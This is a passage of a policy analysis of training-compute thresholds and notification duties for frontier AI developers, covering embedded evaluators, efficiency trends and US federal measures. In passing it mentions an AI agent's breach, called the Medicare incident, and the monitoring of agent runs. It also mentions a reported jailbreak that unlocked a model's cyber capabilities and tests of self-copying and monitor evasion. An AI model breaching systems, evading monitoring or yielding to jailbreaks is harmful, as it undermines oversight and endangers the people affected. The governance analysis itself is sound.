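Between those two essays, in September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with continuing access similar to an employee's. He suggested METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as a possible evaluator. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Constantin adds that they would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would be free to publish their findings.

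Anthropic committed to the arrangement unilaterally and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. thezvi welcomed both commitments but thought neither company was providing the full access it had promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

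Embedded evaluators could give the public information that no notice contains, such as whether a company isolates its agents during tests. They would be less useful for finding a particular breach. A small team could not have read billions of runs to find the Medicare agent, although it could have asked whether anyone was monitoring those runs. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can narrow or end the evaluators' access.

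### What supporters of separation can answer

Supporters of separate thresholds reply that officials cannot question a developer about a training run they don't know about. Notification would not have stopped the Medicare agent, but a government that knew which companies were training large models could ask them how they control their agents. This argument holds only if the law also obliges developers to respond. A notification regime therefore needs at least a power to request information, even if most developers never receive a request.

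*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, offers some support for putting information first. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to reduce this problem by making companies disclose evidence about their risk management, which public bodies can check and legislators can use. Amodei followed much the same sequence when he supported transparency in 2025 and binding rules in 2026. But SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage risk, so its record will not show whether notice of training runs is enough.

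Supporters can also point out that models above a higher threshold would still face requirements. OpenAI trains some of the largest models in the world, and would probably have remained subject to testing and containment rules even if their threshold had risen to 10^26 FLOP. The incidents would then be evidence for having some requirements, but much weaker evidence about where the threshold should be. But Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", so a smaller model with internet access and few safeguards might have managed it too.

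A legislature could respond by applying containment, monitoring and incident reporting from 10^25 FLOP, alongside notification, and reserving only the most expensive tests and audits for models above 10^26. In the earlier example, where a notice took 20 hours and a set of tests 2,000, adding 200 hours of such duties to each run would preserve about 90% of the saving from a higher shared threshold. Monitoring may be far more expensive than this example assumes, however. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of past activity for similar incidents. A smaller developer would have much less to search, but nobody has yet published a comparable figure for one.

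## The case that training compute should not decide who reports

Supporters of separate thresholds and critics of relaxed requirements disagree about what developers should have to do, but both would use training compute to decide who sends a notice. A third group opposes using compute even for that. They argue that if compute no longer tracks what models can do, a government will receive notices about the wrong training runs and may wrongly believe that it knows who is building dangerous systems.

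### Hooker's argument

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, set out the first full version of this view in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that FLOP is not a meaningful measure of risk and that a fixed number is not a sensible way to respond to risk.

Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of language models, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data and training techniques, and expects that a new architecture could one day make any existing threshold irrelevant. However, these comparisons use parameter counts, which are only one factor in 6 × P × D. A small model trained on far more text may have used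 nearly as much compute as a large one.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict how much compute makes a model dangerous. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, have held up only for a model's loss. Some practical abilities, such as writing code, have improved fairly predictably with scale, while others have improved erratically. A regulator needs at least a rough prediction to choose a threshold, and Hooker found that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26.

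Her third complaint is that the rules did not specify how to count compute. It was unclear whether a product built from several modest models should count as one system, or who should do the counting when one company releases a model and another continues training it. Executive Order 14110 had a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which a developer could have avoided by keeping such data below half of the total. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled some of the counting questions, which weakens this part of her case.

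Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Auditors would concentrate on the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index that combines compute with other indicators of risk, such as specialised benchmarks. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60% of median income, so it moves as wages grow. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on her essay, is milder and also allows for other measures alongside compute.

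Such a ranking could help officials choose which models to audit, as Hooker proposes. It would work badly as a trigger for notification because officials can rank only the models they know about, so developers would have to report to them first. Benchmark scores also do not exist until there is a model to test. Her proposal therefore needs some kind of notification duty as well.

### The same capability for less compute

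*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The table applies these two rates, and an intermediate one, to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column assumes the H100-class chip from the earlier example, which performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year at 40% utilisation.

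| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until one chip could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 12 months | 4 years |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | 2 years |

At the slowest rate, after two years a developer using the latest methods could match or beat the original model with any run between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26, and a notice threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss all of these runs. The 3.6 × 10^25 run would match a model that had taken 3.2 × 10^26 two years earlier, yet its developer would not have to notify the government. A threshold of 10^25 would still catch all these runs, but only for about another five weeks, and at the fastest rate it would have stopped catching them all long before.

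How much this matters depends on what the notices are for. If officials want to know who is training the most advanced models, a fixed threshold can work for a long time, because the largest developers also gain from efficiency and may keep their training runs just as big. If officials are worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall to a ninth of its level in two years, even at the slowest rate of efficiency gains. *The Closing Window* predicts that compute-based governance will eventually become infeasible if progress continues, for example if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

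However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and test better methods, and that some innovations require training large models. A notice that covers only the final run leaves this work out. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users.

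Developers can also stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student nearly as capable as its teacher but trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The government would probably have received a notice about the teacher, but that helps much less if the student belongs to a different company than if one company trained both. Fenwick notes that, as a backstop, the AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model by benchmarks and other indicators, but it could do so only once the model existed.

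### Reinforcement learning and inference

Until recently, developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything that followed. That changed around September 2024, when they learned to use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train models that reason at length before responding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training achieve what previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training.

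Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, but outperformed it on many useful tasks. Ranking the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order. But a threshold only separates models above it from models below it, and Epoch AI gives no figure that would put GPT-5 under 10^25. Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training compute, scaling it further means increasing total compute, so GPT-6 would probably need more than either model.

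The same article warns about moving thresholds. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute of the largest models grew about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would have grown 56-fold over the period, and a threshold set at one-tenth of it would have reached 5.6 times GPT-4's compute, more than most of the best models used.

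Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that companies slow the development of AI by adopting a common limit on pre-training loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that reinforcement learning could make a model much more capable without changing that loss. In December 2026, Anthropic published his comparison of OpenAI's models, which is reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news article. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have blocked it before blocking o3, the more capable model. The comparison matters for compute thresholds because compute is linked to risk first through its effect on loss.

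Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with much less. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Nobody outside the company has checked the numbers.

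If they are right, a notice threshold of 10^26 would already miss many of the models that governments most want to hear about. IT之家 also reports that McCandlish said reliance on 10^26 had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. That would undercut the assumption that OpenAI's models would have stayed in scope at the higher threshold, though he acknowledged that Anthropic does not know how much compute other developers use. He favours a lower threshold, but also wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not only the size of a single training run. Anthropic treated 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and has argued for 10^25 since June.

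Lowering a training compute threshold does not cover inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Reasoning models tend to do better on hard problems when given more inference compute, so a developer can get more from a model without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing rules all attach duties to training compute and none to inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra inference could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it. However, the gains can level off, and a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute.

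*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. Such a measure would be an awkward trigger for notice, because total compute would depend on how people used the model, which the developer cannot know when training starts.

### Duties based on the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that legal coverage depend on the company rather than the model. They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Similarly, an AI company that guards its research secrets badly or hires a saboteur is dangerous no matter how much compute it used to train its latest model.

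They also think that training compute will become harder to define. If a model keeps learning after release, the law would have to say whether all its later use counts as training. If an AI system discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a model below the threshold, it is unclear whether the new model should be covered because the old one was. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

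Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the duty can begin before training does. But the trigger identifies only the company, not its individual training runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular disclosures, with extra ones when a developer makes a major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. Starting a large run could be such a decision, but a legislature that wanted notice of every large run would have to require it and define "large", which would bring back some of the definitions Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid.

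The other weakness of a $1 billion test is that it leaves out many developers. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 3.6 × 10^25 run, which takes 25 million chip-hours, would cost $50 million, and a 10^26 run would cost about $140 million. A well-funded startup could carry out either without coming near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate by itself if dangerous capabilities spread to developers behind the frontier. Epoch AI's review of 2025 suggests that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in open models in less than a year.

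Companies might also try to divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this, as they already do in banking and labour law. They also think any attempt would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

A revenue test, which some state laws combine with a compute threshold, is less useful for early notice. A company spends money on training before it has a product to sell, so a new laboratory with billions from investors might have no revenue when its first large training run begins.

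Another option is to keep measuring compute but add it up across the company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log all the chip-hours it uses and the purpose of each job, including experiments and running models for customers. Their aim is to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a government could also use the records to see research that a notice about one training run omits. This would require far more paperwork. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, and think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

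### Duties based on capability

A capability threshold is based on what worries regulators. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the testing body CAISI define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks, and update the definition over time. The think tank notes that the AI Act already defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified benchmark. Kaplan would combine general benchmarks, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research.

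None of these can give notice before training starts. A law could ask developers to predict what a planned model will be able to do, but Hooker's evidence on scaling suggests that such predictions would often be wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training. They also say that a trigger based on abilities would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties or disclose them.

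Ball and Ramakrishnan cautiously consider applying rules to any developer that has already produced a model with clearly dangerous capabilities. If those rules included a duty to announce each new training run in advance, the government would get early notice of that developer's later runs, but not of the run that produced the dangerous model.

| Trigger | Can it give notice before training starts? | What it is most likely to miss |
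|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a run | Yes, from the planned total | Efficient or distilled models, and gains from inference |
| Developer's spending | Yes, if planned spending counts | Large runs by companies below the limit |
| Developer's revenue | Only for companies already selling enough | New laboratories without products |
| Capability of the model | No | Everything until someone tests the model |
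| Capability of the developer's earlier models | Yes, from the next run onwards | The first dangerous model |

### Objections to notice itself

Some opponents would object to any duty to notify, whatever triggered it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in November 2026 that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs could raise costs for smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as much. Four days later Anthropic said most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, so a threshold near 10^27 would exclude them. Sacks was also criticising a threshold for safety rules, and a notice alone would cost a small developer far less.

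A duty to notify may create more work than filling in the form. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to keep some models just under a compute threshold, and regulators to respond by investigating how they train. A company that never crosses the threshold could then spend more time proving that than it would have spent on a notice. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less compute. Developers already have a strong commercial reason to do so, and avoiding a short form would add little to it. Avoiding expensive tests would add much more, which favours keeping the notification duty separate from safety requirements.

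Developers have better reason to worry about confidentiality. They usually keep their compute figures secret, and McCandlish conceded that publishing Anthropic's would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Once a model is on sale, anyone who knows how much compute went into it can judge how efficient its developer's methods are. A government could keep the notices confidential, as it does with other commercial information, but developers would have to trust it to prevent leaks, and the risk grows with each detail added to the form.

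The fear that notification will lead to licensing has some basis in what supporters of notification have written. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* describes thresholds above which developers would have to report training and accept monitoring, and might face a ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends compute as a trigger because it would affect only a few companies, once or twice a year. It would then authorise only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky models, and it suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on taking part.

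Notification does make licensing easier to introduce, because the authorities would already have a list of developers to license. But a legislature would still have to pass the licensing law, and it can make that step more visible by stating in the notification law that developers may proceed without waiting for a reply. Changing what triggers notification offers no protection against licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, say that rules for large developers could range from simple transparency to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power stations.

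### How good a filter has to be

Defenders of compute accept most of the evidence against it but argue that a first filter only has to catch most of the training runs of interest at low cost. Heim and Koessler call it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because capability tests supplement the filter. They also regard "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better methods, as highly promising. Both they and CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describe compute as relatively easy to measure and verify.

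This reply is stronger for notices than for tests, because a mistaken notice costs little. On the earlier figures, a government could lower the notice threshold far enough to cover 100 more runs for the cost of testing one model. That would let it keep up with the slower estimates of efficiency gains for several years, but not with a 60-fold annual gain, which would require lowering the threshold from 10^25 to below 3 × 10^21 in two years. Kumar and Manning forecast that even a fixed threshold will cover more models each year, and at the faster estimated rates the total would become unmanageable.

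The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore counts heavily against a notice threshold of 10^26 FLOP and less heavily against one of 10^25. It also suggests using more than one trigger. Transformer points to versions of SB 1047 that covered models trained with more than a certain amount of compute or money, or models with similar capabilities, and calls this a fudge worth accepting. A notice law could require every developer to report runs above 10^25 FLOP, and developers that spend more than $1 billion a year to report runs above 10^24. The compute test would cover the startup with the 3.6 × 10^25 run, and the spending test would add many of the smaller, efficient models that large laboratories train. A small company that distilled a capable model from someone else's would still not have to report it, and the government would have to find that model after its release.

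The remaining disputes are partly legal and partly practical. Separate thresholds are of little use if a duty to notify cannot legally survive the removal of the safety requirements around it. The three positions also differ on what a higher threshold would no longer cover, since Sacks thinks it would mainly be small developers and Anthropic thinks it would include some of its own best models. They disagree about whether legislators can tier duties, by compute or by developer, without leaving gaps or making the rules too complicated to follow. Whatever triggers a notice, it is useful only if officials can check it and use it.

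## Can a notification duty stand alone? The US federal record since 2023

For almost a year from January 2024, the US government could require the largest American AI developers to report what they were training, under an order that did not oblige them to test a model or wait for permission. This is close to the notification duty that supporters of separate thresholds want. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal duty has replaced it. Later federal measures include voluntary access and export licences, along with proposals for audits and emergency powers. They differ in how much the government would learn about a training run that had just begun, and about who was conducting it.

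### What Executive Order 14110 required

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports on three subjects from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain powerful models.

One thing companies had to report was any ongoing or planned activity to train such a model, along with the physical and digital protections around the training process. This was notice of a training run. Because it covered plans, the duty could begin before any computation took place, and companies had to keep their reports up to date.

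Companies also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights (the numerical values it acquires in training) and how they protected them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so officials would have learned who controlled it after training. The order set no minimum standard of security, so a company that reported weak protections could still have complied.

The remaining reports concerned red-teaming. Companies had to submit results from tests based on guidance that NIST, the federal standards agency, was supposed to write. Until the guidance existed, they had to submit the results of any tests they had conducted on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, or a model's ability to copy itself, and had no results to submit if they had run none. They also had to describe what they had done in response.

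These clauses only required companies to report, sometimes in detail. They did not require companies to wait for a reply, pass a test or fix a fault.

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", defined partly as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order also set an interim compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce was to replace these numbers with its own technical conditions and update them regularly, so it could have raised or lowered the threshold without a new order. But the same threshold triggered all three kinds of report.

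The order would not have required the developer to report the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run used as an example throughout. The order also required reports on large computing clusters, but the developer's 16,000 chips have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, well below the cluster threshold of 10^20.

For a larger run, the government should have learned that it was under way and who was conducting it. The drafting left some doubt about this, because the interim threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which literally describes a finished model. The duty to report planned activities makes little sense on that reading, and Commerce's later rule avoided the problem by referring to training runs instead.

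### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

An executive order cannot create a duty for private companies without some authority behind it, and this one relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president take steps to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 authorises him to demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from any person, as he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the act. This power specifically covers studies of what the country's industrial base can do. Earlier delegations had given the power to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls and surveys defence-related industries.

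In a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024), the Bureau explained how AI models fit the act. Makers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance equipment and security software already use AI, and powerful general models could improve all these products. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models, and whether to encourage more. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military uses where a mistake could kill someone, and whether enemies could sabotage them. Finally, it had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use similar models to develop weapons.

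The most obvious objection is that these reports are only distantly related to defence production. Many developers train general models for consumers and businesses. If a possible military use brings a product under the act, a president could demand reports about almost any technology. Questions about biological weapons and self-copying models also look more like public-safety regulation than a survey of suppliers. And a survey normally covers an industry at a single point in time, whereas the order created a duty with no end date.

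The Bureau answered the last point by saying that the industry needs "ongoing assessment" because AI will affect so much of national defence. The wording of section 705 helps the Bureau on the other points, since it covers "any person" and leaves much to the president's discretion. But the act lets the president obtain only information needed for the act's purposes, and the dispute is over how broadly to read those purposes.

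The objections are weaker against a simple notice. Industrial surveys are largely meant for counting producers and finding out what they plan to make. A test of whether a model can copy itself is harder to connect with defence supply. A government that had asked only who was training large models would probably have had a stronger legal case than one that asked for everything in section 4.2.

The power also covers only information. Section 705, as the Bureau described it, would not have allowed Commerce to order a company to test or secure its model. So the notification duty had its own legal basis and did not depend on a safety requirement.

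### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

Under the order alone, the Bureau had to ask companies questions. Its proposed rule would have required them to notify it each quarter without being asked.

The rule applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It seems not to have covered subsidiaries that American companies incorporated and operated abroad. Those covered would have to report if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The same applied to clusters above a set speed. The Bureau left models trained on biological data to a separate survey.

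| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Email notice of activities planned for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to the Bureau's questions about those activities | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correction of an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after the Bureau points it out |
| Answers to further questions | 7 days, unless the Bureau grants an extension |
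| Confirmation that there is nothing to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after the last quarter with reportable activity |

The notice was short, and the detailed questions came afterwards. The questions had to cover the three subjects in the executive order, but the Bureau could add others, including any activity or risk that raised national security concerns. A bare notification duty would not give officials this power to request more information. But the same threshold applied to both the notice and the questions, so any company that emailed a notice also had to answer the questions.

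Looking six months ahead would usually have been enough to give notice before training began, but a quarterly schedule leaves gaps. Suppose a developer had 50,000 chips like those in the earlier example and decided on 16 April to start a run of just over 10^26 operations the next day. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about 58 days and finish in mid-June, but the next notice would not be due until 15 July. A rule requiring an update whenever plans changed would have closed this gap with little added burden.

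The rule also counted a combined multiply-and-add as two operations and defined training to include reinforcement learning from human feedback and other fine-tuning. It was less clear about whether developers should add the stages together. It defined a "training run" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. If a developer spent 6 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would on its own. This ambiguity would matter more today because reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of training compute.

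#### Companies and hours

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. It expected companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the new reports.

If 15 companies shared that work, each would spend about 333 hours a year. The earlier comparison of a shared threshold with separate ones assumed that a notice takes 20 hours and a set of tests takes 2,000. If a notice takes 333 hours instead, and each company has one covered run a year, separate thresholds would still preserve about 86% of the saving from raising a shared threshold. If only five companies shared the work, each would spend 1,000 hours a year, and separate thresholds would preserve about 67% of the saving.

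These percentages overstate the burden of notification alone, since the Bureau's estimate also covers reports on clusters and answers to its questions. They suggest that answering the follow-up questions would take most of the work. A government that wanted to cover smaller runs without adding much work could collect the notification email from every developer and send the detailed questions to only a few.

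#### Comments on the proposal

The Bureau asked the public how often companies should report, how it should collect and store such sensitive information, and whether it had chosen the right thresholds. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the reliance on computing thresholds. The think tank later raised the same objection when it called for definitions based on capability. The objection is more about which companies should report than about whether any should.

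The Defense Production Act would have protected the confidentiality of developers' submissions better than a new register might. It forbids publishing what companies submit unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. A register under a different law would need a similar provision.

### What the government received, and why the duty ended

The Bureau had started collecting information well before it proposed the rule. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after President Biden signed the order, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. According to the Federal Register notice, the Bureau collected information through this survey, and companies that had answered it completely would later have to report only changes.

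The notice gives neither the number of companies that replied nor what they reported. Confidentiality protects the developers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether officials learned anything new. The Bureau can survey only the companies it already knows about. The proposed rule would have made developers responsible for reporting, so it might have revealed runs by companies the Bureau had never heard of.

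The rule did not get that far. In November 2024, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in the entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Two months later, on his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded the order the rule was based on. He did so through Executive Order 14148, titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

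Executive Order 14110 also covered workers, civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI, and revoking it removed the notification duty along with the rest. The president did not have to find that notices were expensive or useless, or consider whether to keep them. The duty disappeared because it was part of a larger order that a new president opposed, even though its compute threshold had never changed. Supporters of separate thresholds worry mostly about a different situation, in which a legislature raises the threshold.

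A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, because an agency normally has to invite public comment before repealing one. But an administration can leave a rule in place and not enforce it. The Trump administration did this with the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 export-control rule that covered model weights, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

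The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act. The Bureau traced its survey power to a 2012 order and had planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for industrial surveys. A later administration could therefore probably ask developers about their training runs again without new legislation, though its successor could stop just as easily.

### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

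When the Trump administration returned to the subject, it focused on finished or nearly finished models. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which the president signed on 2 June, has no compute threshold. Under the order, several agencies must develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

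The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Defense One (2026) reported that the administration had dropped an earlier, stricter version two weeks before, after companies complained of overregulation, and that an outline had included 90 days of access instead of 30. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets the final order as an attempt to get a view into advanced systems without a formal approval process.

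That visibility comes late. Suppose the developer in the example finishes its 65-day run, then spends another 60 days on further training and testing before giving its partners access. The 30-day window would open on day 95, a month after the main run ended. Officials could learn about the run sooner only if the developer chose to approach them during training. A developer that did not approach them would break no rule, and the government might never learn about its run.

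The benchmark is also a poor way to decide who should give notice. Because it is classified, a developer may not be able to tell whether its model will qualify. It measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology might not be covered. These problems matter less for the order's own purpose, which is to give the government and the operators of critical infrastructure a head start on fixing security flaws.

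Under the order's clause on licensing, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Officials cannot use that section to create a licence, but the clause does not cancel powers they hold under other laws. Defense One overstated the clause when it wrote that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements on AI products. The clause does not mention notification, so a president could keep the policy against licensing and still require developers to report large runs, using the Defense Production Act as Biden did.

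### The Fable 5 directive

Although that order required no licence, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter ten days later, on 12 June 2026, that it needed one to give any foreign person access to Fable 5, its most powerful model, or to a related model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

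The government's concern was a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. According to public reports summarised by Mayer Brown, another American company had warned officials that researchers could use one to reach the model's full cyber capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed this, saying that the demonstration it had seen exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

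Commerce relied on a 2018 law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote access to the model as an export, although three of its advisory opinions had said that remote use of cloud software was generally not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

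On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the controls for Mythos 5, and four days later it withdrew the controls, according to Digital Policy Alert. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

The episode complicates the fear that a notification duty leads to licensing. Developers had no federal duty to report training runs in June 2026, yet the government imposed a licence on one company without using a compute threshold. The government did not need a register to find Anthropic, because the company had worked with it for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. Refusing to create a notification duty would therefore not have protected developers from this kind of intervention.

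A notice would not have improved the intervention either, because officials already knew who had trained the model and had helped to test it. They lacked an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before they intervened, and a procedure for intervening. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and bases decisions on technical facts. This supports the critics' point that information is of limited use without rules for using it.

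The directive covered access to models that Anthropic had already built, so it gave the government no general way to learn about new training runs. A broader control of the same kind could have revealed them indirectly. Mayer Brown warns that, on a wide reading, a company might need a licence for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems. Most large developers would presumably have to apply before such employees could work on a new model, and the application would reveal the project. The government would then be notified through a licensing regime, a combination that supporters of a separate notification duty hope to avoid.

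### Proposals in Congress

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law to fill the gap. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes the United States as having no single, comprehensive federal AI law. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Most leading proposals focus on tests, incidents and emergency powers. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and, for Anthropic's draft, on Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The last column gives the likely effect of the main duties the two firms describe.

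| Proposal | Main duties or powers | Would government learn that a run had begun? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, independent audits, continuing safety assessments and emergency orders | Perhaps through an audit or assessment, but not necessarily at the start |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Risk tests, safety plans, public reports on new models, incident reports and regular outside reviews | Perhaps through a review, otherwise when the developer reports on the model |
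| SAFE AI Act | Testing and verification of models through a process led by NIST | Probably when the model is ready to test |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A technical means of shutting systems down, and government power to order it | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause in advanced development until a new federal agency exists | Not during the pause; later, it would depend on the agency's rules |

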